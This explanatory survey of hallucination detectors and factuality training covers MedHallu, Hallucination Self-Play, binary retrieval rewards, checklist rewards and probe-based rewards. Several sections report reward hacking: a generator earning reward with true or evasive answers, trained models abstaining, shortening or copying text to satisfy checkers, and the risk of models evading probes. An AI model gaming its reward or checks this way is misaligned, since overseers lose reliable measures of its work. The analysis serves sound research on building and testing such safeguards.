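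In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference text helps models recognise hallucinated answers. They took 10,000 questions and correct answers based on medical research papers and had a language model write a hallucinated answer to each question. They then tested various models, none specially trained as checkers, with and without the relevant passage from the paper.

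The passage raised the average F1 of nine general models other than GPT-4o from 53.3 to 78.4 per cent. GPT-4o improved from 73.7 to 87.7 overall, and from 62.5 to 81.1 on the hardest answers, which had fooled all three models used to select them. Four models specialised in medicine gained less on average, from 52.2 to 66.0, and one of them got worse. Medical training evidently did not make up for the lack of a source or ensure that a model could use one well.

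The absolute scores should be read with some caution. The researchers generally kept a false answer only if it fooled at least one of three models, and then tested those same models along with others, which put the three at a disadvantage. Their definition of hallucination is also unusually broad. About 76 per cent of the false answers belong to a category for misunderstood questions. In their example, the question is about vitamin C and survival from sepsis, and the reply says only that the vitamin is soluble in water and helps the immune system. That reply is irrelevant but true, so a checker that compared it with a suitable document would be right to pass it.

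Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure", this time without the passage.

| Model | F1 when it had to decide | F1 with "not sure" allowed | Share of items it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 79.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.9% | 76.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 69.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 66.6% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.9% | 58.5% | 69.7% |

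The "not sure" option raised GPT-4o's F1 by about 6 points, but the model left two-thirds of the items undecided. A hospital that used it this way would need people to check those items. GPT-4o mini improved by a similar amount while declining only 1.6 per cent of items. That is too few to explain the gain, so the option must also have changed its verdicts on other items. Giving GPT-4o the passage raised its F1 by more than twice as much as the "not sure" option did.

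### Errors in the document and failures of retrieval

A checker inherits any errors in its document, and using several documents does not necessarily help. MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one document supports it, so a single outdated page can lead it to accept a false claim even when four current pages contradict that claim. RT4CHART's first stage gives priority to contradictions instead, so the outdated page would count against a true claim. Neither rule determines which page is right. To do that, the system would need other information, such as the pages' dates.

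The checker also depends on the search that supplies its documents. In the subscription example, the claim about priority email support failed because none of the four sentences mentioned it. If the company describes that support on a page the search did not return, "not mentioned" is the right verdict on the retrieved text even though the claim is true.

A better checker cannot correct for a failed search. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 true claims and the search finds the supporting passage for 850 of them. A checker that never misread a document would still flag the other 150, and if the filter deleted them, users would lose true information. A failed search can also let a false claim through, for example if it returns an old price list but misses the notice that replaced it.

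Searching separately for each claim can find more evidence, but each claim must make sense on its own. A search for "It lasts 14 days" is unlikely to find the right page. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to include the missing context. This did not improve verdicts in their tests, where the documents were already available, but they expect it to matter when a system has to find the documents first.

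Most trained checkers give the same label to claims that the documents contradict and claims that they do not mention. Separate labels are useful because a system could remove a contradicted claim at once, but search again for evidence about an unmentioned one.

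## Hallucination Self-Play, where a generator and a detector train each other

Most trained checkers, including MiniCheck and FactCG, learn from synthetic errors that a fixed model writes before training begins. These errors can be much easier to spot than natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that a trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on the artificial errors in HaluEval, but no detector it tested reached 0.7 on natural hallucinations in answers based on documents.

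A detector that already catches nearly all of its training examples learns little from more of the same kind. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a generator of harder examples alongside the detector. Both start as copies of one small language model. The generator learns to write answers that a document does not support and that the detector has trouble recognising as unsupported, while the detector learns to recognise them. The term "self-play" comes from programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

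*SPC* (2025) earlier set up a similar contest for step-by-step reasoning. A "sneaky generator" replaced a correct step in a solution with a wrong one, and a critic tried to catch it. The winner scored 1 point and the loser −1. In programming, running the code can show whether an error is real. Claims about a document have no equally reliable test, which caused the main difficulty in Hallucination Self-Play.

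### One round of training

The researchers train the detector on RAGTruth's human labels before the first round so that it can already detect some hallucinations. Given a document and an answer, it lists the words it classifies as unsupported. If it lists any, the answer counts as hallucinated. The generator starts with only a prompt to write a fluent and plausible answer that contradicts the passages or adds something they do not support.

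The questions come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of 113,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia and designed to require facts from several documents. An example in the self-play prompts concerns the chemist Claude-Auguste Lamy, who discovered thallium independently of an English chemist. The question is when the English chemist, William Crookes, died, and the answer is 1919.

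A full round then runs as follows:

1. The generator writes several false answers to each question, for instance that Crookes died in 1905.
2. The detector, which does not change at this stage, judges each answer ten times. Its output includes some randomness, so its verdicts can differ.
3. The program converts the detector's success rate into a reward and uses it to train the generator by reinforcement learning.
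4. The improved generator, now fixed, writes a new batch of hallucinations. The program scores them with the old detector and keeps those with a positive reward as negative examples.
5. The original model, without the generator's training, answers questions faithfully. The program checks its answers against the known correct ones and uses those that pass as positive examples.
6. The detector judges a balanced mixture of both. It earns 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and learns from this reward in the same way.

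The next round begins with the improved detector. Each training stage uses 10,000 examples.

Hallucination Self-Play does not use HotpotQA's own answers as positive examples because those answers are much shorter than a chatbot's replies. A detector trained on them might learn to classify any short answer as free of hallucination. The detector could still rely on differences in style, since the trained generator writes all the negative examples and the original model writes all the positive ones, and their styles may differ. However, neither model wrote the answers in the RAGTruth test, so the detector could not score well there just by recognising the generator's style.

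The detector's reward in step 6 depends only on its verdict. If it flags the answer about Crookes because of the words "English chemist" and misses the actual error, "1905", it still receives the reward. Yang and colleagues chose this simple reward because a small generator cannot reliably mark its own errors. Self-play could therefore improve the detector's verdicts without improving its ability to show readers what is wrong.

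### Rewarding errors that are hard but detectable

Let s be the share of the ten tries in which the detector flags the answer. The generator's basic reward is

r = 0 if s = 0, and r = 1 − s otherwise

| Tries in which the detector flags the answer | Success rate, s | Reward, r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |

The generator does best with an error that the detector catches only once. An error that it never catches earns nothing, because the detector could not learn from it. The reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same example:

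advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the detector makes eight attempts at an example and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the detector learns nothing from the example.

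Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *SOPO* when they trained a detector to mark hallucinated words. To address it, they used a larger model to generate comments and guiding questions about the detector's failed attempts. Hallucination Self-Play is instead designed to supply examples of suitable difficulty.

The formula follows one in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a single model to write programming puzzles and solve them. In that system, Python runs each program to confirm that the puzzle works and to find the correct answer, so a puzzle the model never solves is still known to be valid. In Hallucination Self-Play, by contrast, an answer that the detector never flags may be a convincing hallucination, or it may be true.

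### How the generator cheated

The basic reward treats everything the generator writes as a hallucination. Suppose the generator correctly answers that Crookes died in 1919. The detector will usually accept this, but the program counts each acceptance as a missed hallucination. If the detector wrongly flags the answer once in ten tries, the generator earns 0.9, the highest possible reward. The true answer would then enter the training data labeled "hallucinated" and teach the detector to reject correct statements.

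Yang and colleagues added two tests, or gates, and an answer has to pass at least one of them to earn a positive reward:

- **The correct answer is missing.** The program searches for the known answer, and a copy of the original model looks for other names for the same thing.
- **The answer contains something new.** A program that recognises names, dates and similar items looks for any that appear in neither the question nor the documents.

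The generator then learned to exploit the scoring in another way, by refusing to answer or giving a vague answer, such as that Crookes was a prominent English chemist active in the mid-19th century. This answer passes the first gate because "1919" is missing, but it states nothing false. The researchers therefore search for typical refusal phrases and use the original model to identify evasive answers. The generator loses 1 point for either.

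The table applies these rules to four answers, assuming that the detector flags each in 3 of 10 tries and that the documents do not mention Oxford.

| Answer | Passes a gate? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Crookes died in 1905." | Yes, 1919 is missing | Reward of 0.7 |
| "Crookes died in 1919." | No | No positive reward |
| "Crookes was a prominent English chemist." | Yes, 1919 is missing | −1, because it is evasive |
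| "Crookes, who taught at Oxford, died in 1919." | Yes, Oxford is new | Reward of 0.7 |

Yang and colleagues describe a penalty for failing both gates, but under their formula a true answer that the detector never flags scores 0, which is no penalty. Training can still make that answer less likely, because GRPO compares it with other answers to the same question that may have scored higher.

The gates detect only some kinds of hallucination. An answer that gives the right year for Crookes's death but claims that Lamy was the English chemist is false, yet it fails both gates because it contains the correct answer and no new name. So does an answer that gives the right year but exaggerates something else in the passages. Training therefore gives the generator little incentive to produce these errors. Exaggeration was the main fault that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries of scientific papers,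 so a detector trained this way may need other examples to learn to detect it.

### Ten outputs checked by hand

To test the safeguards, the researchers removed them in turn. They used a smaller generator, Qwen3-4B, on 500 questions and checked ten random outputs from each version by hand.

| Version | Real hallucinations among ten outputs | Outputs with a positive reward | Average reward of those outputs |
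|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9 | 91 of 500 | 0.288 |
| Without the penalty for empty answers | 7 | 277 of 500 | 0.333 |
| Without the gates | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |
| Without either | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |

Without the gates, the generator earned the highest average reward but produced no hallucinations in a sample of ten outputs, which is a clear case of reward hacking. With so few outputs, nine hallucinations in ten are compatible with a true share of about 56 to almost 100 per cent, and none in ten with a share of up to about 31 per cent. The sample is large enough to show that the gates matter, but too small to show that the penalty for empty answers raised the share of real hallucinations from seven in ten to nine.

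An average reward of exactly 1 also does not fit the published formula, which gives at most 0.9 with ten tries. It would fit a version without the rule that sets the reward to 0 when the detector never succeeds. If the researchers used such a version, the comparison overstates the reward for true answers under the full formula, though true answers would still be rewarded when the detector raised an occasional false alarm.

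The full method kept only 18 per cent of its outputs. The kept outputs had an average reward of 0.288, which means the detector had caught them in about 71 per cent of tries, so many were only moderately difficult to detect. If one in ten of the kept outputs was true, a balanced set of 10,000 examples would contain about 500 correct answers labelled "hallucinated".

Experiments with programming puzzles also suggest that such filters matter more than the details of the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and predict their output. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy was about 14 per cent before training. It rose to between 67 and 71 per cent in all three versions with the filter and fell below 1 per cent in all four without it. The filter kept training stable even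 when the reward measured only how much the model's answers agreed with each other.

Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected programs through. At a leak of 5 per cent, the gap between the model's reward for agreement and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems held up until the leak was much larger. A self-play detector could also develop faults before its test scores reveal them. The comparison is loose, though, because that model was rewarded for agreeing with itself, while the detector is rewarded for matching a label that is usually right.

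### Why the detector stays useful as the generator improves

Unlike in an ordinary generative adversarial network, the developers keep the detector and use the generator only to produce negative examples. Yang and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the generator to write falsehoods that are hard to detect, and they intend it for use only within the training loop.

The two methods also reward different things. If an adversarial generator matches the reference text perfectly, the discriminator cannot tell the two apart. In self-play, the gates are meant to keep the generator's answers unsupported. "Crookes died in 1905" still conflicts with a document that gives 1919, however natural the sentence becomes. A perfect detector could therefore still tell supported from unsupported answers by reading the document, which the discriminator in a standard adversarial network does not receive.

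### Results on RAGTruth

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of detector. One is trained in the ordinary way on RAGTruth's human labels and gives its verdict directly. The other writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows F1 scores in per cent for each of RAGTruth's three tasks and their unweighted average.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Descriptions from data | Average |
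|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, direct, human labels only | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 7B, direct, after one round | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama 8B, direct, human labels only | 74.2 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 8B, direct, after one round | 74.8 | 68.8 | 91.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen 7B, with reasoning, before self-play | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen 7B, with reasoning, after one round | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
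| Qwen 7B, with reasoning, after two rounds | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 7B, with reasoning, after three rounds | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 62.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 74.5 |

One round raised the average for the direct detectors by 1.6 points with Qwen and 1.1 with Llama. The gains are small but appear in both model families. Qwen's average recall rose from 77.4 to 80.1 per cent while its precision hardly changed, so it found more hallucinations, and about the same share of its flags were false alarms.

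The detector with reasoning improved more, from 70.1 to 74.3, but remained well below the direct detector trained only on human labels. Almost three-quarters of the gain came from descriptions based on structured data, although self-play used only questions and answers. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that the reasoning skills transfer to other tasks.

The detector may also simply have become more likely to flag answers. On these descriptions, its recall rose from 61.1 to 77.2 per cent and its precision fell from 88.3 to 86.1. If 600 of the 900 test descriptions contain hallucinations, about the same share as in the full dataset, the detector would catch nearly 100 more hallucinations and raise about 26 more false alarms. The share of correct descriptions that it wrongly flags would rise from about 16 to 25 per cent. This trade-off raises F1 because most of the descriptions contain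 hallucinations, but a company whose chatbot rarely makes errors might not want the extra false alarms.

GPT-4o and the small detector have nearly equal averages, but they make different errors. GPT-4o found 83.1 per cent of the hallucinated answers, with a precision of 68.3 per cent. The small detector found 72.4 per cent, with a precision of 77.2 per cent. GPT-4o would suit a user who most wants to avoid missed hallucinations, while the small detector would suit one who wants fewer false alarms.

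The small detector had also learned how RAGTruth's annotators apply their rules. For example, Niu and colleagues counted it as a hallucination if a description treated an empty field in the data as "no", such as by stating that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when the data do not record whether it does. Yang and colleagues' published prompt for this task does not mention the rule, so a general model has to guess it, while a detector can learn it from the labels.

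Learning from those labels also has a drawback, because the annotators missed many errors. LettuceDetect, another detector trained on RAGTruth, had a recall of 76 or 78 per cent on the original labels, depending on its size. On the more complete labels by Yu and colleagues, its recall was only 54.5 per cent, although its precision was 90.7 per cent. Detectors trained on the original labels may therefore learn to miss the same kinds of errors as the annotators. The scores for Hallucination Self-Play are based on the original labels, so they do not show whether it has the same weakness.

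### A fixed generator and other test sets

Yang and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which the generator did not change. After two rounds, the detector scored 73.6, compared with 73.8 for the full method. At least up to that point, this small difference gives little support to their argument that a detector soon runs out of things to learn from a fixed generator.

On LLM-AggreFact, self-play raised the detector's average score from 82.5 to 84.4. Yang and colleagues list 86.4 for FaithLens, the checker by Si and colleagues, but that figure appears to be an average over 12 tasks, one of which is not in LLM-AggreFact. FaithLens's listed scores on the 11 LLM-AggreFact tasks average 86.8, which would put it 2.4 points ahead of the self-play detector.

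Other reasoning detectors have done better on RAGTruth with more outside help. Dong and colleagues started with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and trained it on reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for about 5,000 examples, keeping the reasoning that best matched the human labels. The unweighted average of the model's three F1 scores was 79.4 per cent after this step and 78.9 per cent after the full training, which aimed mainly at marking the right words. Part of the lead over 74.3 per cent may come from the newer starting model, so we can't tell from it how much Gemini's reasoning helped.

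### The claim of "no external supervision"

Yang and colleagues' framework relies on people's work in several places, so their claim that it improves a small model "without external supervision" is not literally true.

The detector first learns from RAGTruth, for which Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields and paid them $25 an hour. The direct detector is trained on these labels. For the reasoning detector, the original model wrote several explanations for each training answer, and the researchers kept only those that found all the words the annotators had marked. Reinforcement learning with the same human labels then produced the baseline of 70.1.

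The self-play rounds also need known answers. The first gate searches for the correct answer from HotpotQA, and the program filters the positive examples using the same answers. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions and answers, according to *QAScore* (2022). The second gate recognises names and dates using a ready-made model from the software library spaCy.

The same paper accurately makes a narrower claim, that no person or larger model wrote the explanations the reasoning detector learned from, and that nobody labelled the new hallucinations one by one. This could save a developer much of the cost of annotation. But a hospital or law firm using the method on its own documents would still need some labelled answers to start with, and a supply of questions with known answers for the self-play.

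### Better detection without a test of prevention

All of these results measure how well the detector classifies existing answers. Yang and colleagues did not use the detector to block or replace a chatbot's answers, or as a reward for training a chatbot to hallucinate less. They did use it to reward the generator, but for writing hallucinations.

The likely benefit of a filter can be only partly estimated. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, one round of self-play raised the direct Qwen detector's recall from 74.4 to 78.1 per cent. A filter that blocked every flagged answer would let through about 22 of every 100 hallucinated answers, compared with 26 before. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, a detector chose between two chatbots' answers. Repeating it with the detectors from before and after self-play would show whether the gain in F1 reduces the hallucinations that readers see.

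## Training a language model against a checker's verdict

A developer can train a chatbot by rewarding it when a checker finds nothing wrong with its answer. This training changes the chatbot itself, so the chatbot needs no filter when it answers. Hallucination Self-Play does the reverse and rewards a generator for writing falsehoods.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their "binary retrieval-augmented reward" is 0 if the checker finds a contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 1 otherwise. The checker is Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model that follows written instructions.

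### One training step

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 picked out those whose answers contained checkable facts. Before training, the researchers searched the web for each original answer, stored up to ten pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. A training step then runs as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 16 prompts.
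2. For each answer, a search program selects the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
3. The checker reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages, and returns 1 or 0.
4. The program compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt, using GRPO, the algorithm behind Hallucination Self-Play.
5. It makes every token of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely. A "KL penalty" for drifting away from the original model limits the change.

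The reward applies to the whole answer, so if an answer fails because one of its ten sentences is wrong, training makes the nine correct sentences less likely too.

The reward rule is more lenient than most checkers because a claim passes even if none of the pages mention it. If the search returns only irrelevant pages, all eight answers receive a reward of 1 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The rule avoids penalizing true answers when a search fails, but it can also pass an invented detail about an obscure subject.

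### Fewer errors with similar skills

Chen and colleagues compared their reward with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and calculates the share that the evidence supports. They also tried preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which averages ten benchmark scores.

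| Model and training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (general chat) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference training | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
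| Binary reward | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

GPT-4.1 mini, a different model from the checker used in training, judged the claims in the long answers, and it required evidence for each claim instead of only looking for contradictions. The improvement therefore can't come only from exploiting that checker's quirks.

The larger model's biographies shrank from 30.0 to 13.6 claims on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that the model drops low-confidence claims and keeps facts it has learned.

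On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per cent. That is a drop of 44.4 percentage points, or 62 per cent in relative terms, though the abstract reports it as "44.4%" fewer incorrect answers. The share it answered correctly also fell, from about 20 to 18 per cent. When the model had to give its best guess, its accuracy was 20.6 per cent, compared with 20.2 before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

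The researchers stopped training if any skill benchmark fell by more than 10 per cent, which partly selected for stable skill scores and makes them somewhat less impressive. The large drop on AlpacaEval with the VeriScore reward is still informative because they stopped that training after about half as many steps.

### What each reward pays for

An answer with nine correct claims out of ten earns 0.9 if the reward is the share of correct claims, but 0 if the reward is all-or-nothing. An answer that says only "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" earns 1 under both, even if it does little to help someone who asked for the tower's history. Chen and colleagues' rule also gives "I don't know" the full reward.

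Under an all-or-nothing reward, each additional uncertain claim lowers an answer's chance of passing. If each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, an answer with ten claims passes 35 per cent of the time and one with five passes 59 per cent of the time, although the expected share of correct claims is 90 per cent in both cases. With 30 claims, only 4 per cent of answers pass, and in about 70 per cent of groups all eight answers fail, so the model learns nothing from those groups. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the binary reward as a baseline, describes it as sparse but robust.

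Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep answers useful, because it keeps the model close to the original, which already gives informative answers. In one test, a penalty weight of 0.001 let the model earn high rewards with very short answers, while a weight of 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with the 8-billion-parameter model still used 0.001, so early stopping may have helped prevent the problem there.

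Other researchers reward useful content directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · R

Here T is the number of claims and F is the number of correct ones. R is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the importance of detail, and μ sets the importance of R.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, instead give each question a checklist of points that a good answer should cover:

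reward = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · R

G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. C, which measures coverage of the checklist, is 0.8 times the share of required points covered, plus up to 0.2 for optional points once all the required ones are covered.

The table applies these rewards to three invented answers. It assumes one claim per sentence, five required points, λ and μ weights of 0.1 each, and a language model that rates the first two answers above the original model's.

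| Answer | Share correct | All or nothing | With detail | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten claims right, four points covered | 0.90 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| Nine claims, all right, four points covered | 1 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.86 |
| One trivial true claim, no points covered | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Both combined rewards score the useful, error-free answer above the trivial one. The checklist reward still scores the trivial answer above a detailed one with a single error, although Wang and colleagues separately penalise answers that are too short to judge. The detail reward avoids that problem but does not weight facts by importance, so a model can raise F by adding correct claims about side issues.

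### Answers that say less

Wang and colleagues measured the loss of detail by training two models with different rewards. In the table, "fully supported" means an answer contained no unsupported or contradicted sentences.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
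| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Shorter answers have fewer chances to contain an error, which could explain much of the gain from the support-only reward. If claims failed independently and at the same rate as before training, cutting DeepSeek's answers from 19.4 to 8.6 claims would raise the share of fully supported answers from 20.6 to about 50 per cent, close to the 51.2 per cent observed. For Qwen, the same rough calculation accounts for about half of the gain. The combined reward improved both support and coverage in each model, but it raised the share of fully supported answers much less than the support-only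 reward did.

The loss also spread to tasks that have little to do with facts. In creative writing, Qwen's win rate against a fixed rival fell from 20.8 to 10.8 per cent with the support-only reward, but rose to 29.2 per cent with the combined reward.

### Copying the documents

When a model receives documents with the question, it can also satisfy a checker easily by copying from them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that the checker rejected sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words 3.7 times as often as sentences that it copied from the documents. They then trained the model to raise the share of its sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck accepted. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. "Empty" sentences are those that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was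 released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Contains the expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

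The reward rose almost to its maximum while the answers became much less useful. A KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. A penalty for copying sharply reduced copying, but the model then refused to answer most questions. In each case the checker's verdicts on individual sentences could be correct, since a copied sentence agrees with its source.

Pham and colleagues solve this by rewarding each sentence separately. A sentence is rewarded only if the model wrote it mostly in its own words, the documents support it, and the question alone does not. GRPO then compares it with the other sentences written for the same question, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from a good sentence beside it.

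The tests covered four models and five sets of questions, with evaluators not used in training. The median error rate among sentences in the model's own words fell by 38 per cent, and the number of such sentences that were supported rose by 46 per cent. People also checked one model's answers to 250 questions and found 24.8 per cent of sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2 per cent before training. However, the trained models refuse less often even when the documents do not contain the answer and a refusal would be better.

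Independent tests also give reason for caution about factuality rewards. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five training methods and compared them on Llama-3.1-8B. None of the published results fully replicated, and no method clearly beat the original model on the common tests. One method, KnowRL, gives credit for abstaining. Its released model declined most SimpleQA questions, which raised its score because the metric excludes refusals.

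Another of the five is the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In Amatya and colleagues' version, 36 per cent of the biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. The method's reward for correct claims would encourage this. They used only a tenth of the published amount of training, so their result does not show what the method would achieve with all of it. They also did not test Chen and colleagues' binary reward.

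### Rewards from a model's internal activations

Running a large checker on every training answer is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes instead. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, built theirs for Google's Gemma-3-12B:

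1. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions four times each.
2. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted about 5 million names, dates and other claims from the answers. It checked each one twice by web search, and the researchers treated the claim as undecided if the verdicts differed. About 65 per cent of the claims were supported and 23 per cent were not.
3. One probe learned to locate claims from Gemma's activations, and another learned to predict which ones Gemini had found unsupported.
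4. Gemma tried to correct or withdraw the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Two more probes learned to predict these grades, one for corrections and one for withdrawals.

During training, Gemma writes an answer, the first two probes flag a suspect claim, and Gemma keeps, corrects or withdraws it. The last two probes supply the reward for a good correction or withdrawal, provided that a copy of the original Gemma judges the text readable and specific. The probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, while Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

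Prasad and colleagues report 58 per cent less hallucination, but most of that depends on probes that keep running while the model answers:

- **10 percentage points** came from the trained model's ordinary answers, which contained about 15.8 false claims instead of 17.5.
- **35 points** came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
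- **13 points** came from the errors that those corrections fixed or withdrew.

Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent without any training when the researchers ran the same probes and inserted its corrections. The trained model on its own therefore accounts for a small part of the headline figure. Its ordinary answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less.

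Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which reads the text that the trained model writes. The trained model can therefore influence the score only through its text. This addresses a common objection to training against a probe, which is that the model will learn to change its activations to get a good score without improving the text.

The probes still worked after training. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose among 32 attempts at each correction, about 55 per cent of the chosen attempts succeeded, whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. The probe for unsupported claims, whose score was never a reward, caught about 61 per cent of false claims, compared with 62 per cent before training. Similarly, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), probes for toxic language still had an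 AUC of at least 0.977 after being used in training. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier than evading the probe in this case, but concede that longer training might change that.

The detailed results do show a different fault. When a probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept the claim in 29 to 44 per cent of cases. The trained model almost never did, because keeping a flagged claim earned no reward. Between 12 and 15 per cent of the probe's flags were false alarms of this kind. The reported 58 per cent already allows for this by counting each true claim that the model changed or withdrew as a new error.

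Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so the model may also have learned to match Gemini's mistaken judgments. The researchers checked samples by hand for such errors.

### Cleaning the training data

Checkers can also improve a model by removing bad examples before training begins. CuratorKIT, a software library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), does this for questions and answers that a language model writes from source documents. A second language model compares each answer with its source passage and scores it from 0 to 1. The library rejects answers below 0.7 and records the reason. It can then try to repair them, for example by regenerating them with less randomness or stricter instructions to follow the source.

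CuratorKIT stores the original passage with each answer, so the checker does not have to search for it. The stored passage gave the two larger checkers only a small advantage in a companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026). The filter's F1 for these checkers was 0.594 and 0.614 with the stored passage, compared with 0.573 and 0.590 with a retrieved one. For the smallest checker, the retrieved passage worked slightly better.

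The effect on the finished model was also small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on filtered and unfiltered data from three generators and tested it on 1,400 examples. Filtering raised the faithfulness score from 0.854 to 0.861 with data from the weakest generator, and from 0.853 to 0.854 with data from the strongest. They applied a general quality filter at the same time, so these gains may not come entirely from the check against the source.

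## A filter for invented legal citations

CuratorKIT uses a language model to judge whether a source passage supports an answer. Checking whether a cited paper or court case exists is simpler, and a program can often do it by looking up the citation. Such checks are needed more now because invented citations regularly appear in research papers and court filings.

### Invented references in research and in court

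Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, which publish work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each reference's title in two large databases. They then used GPT-4o-mini to set aside references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

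A title that no database contains may still be real, for instance one from an obscure journal. The share of references with no database match was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The researchers treated the earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the excess as hallucinated. In August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91 per cent on SSRN (social sciences). They extended these trends to December and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

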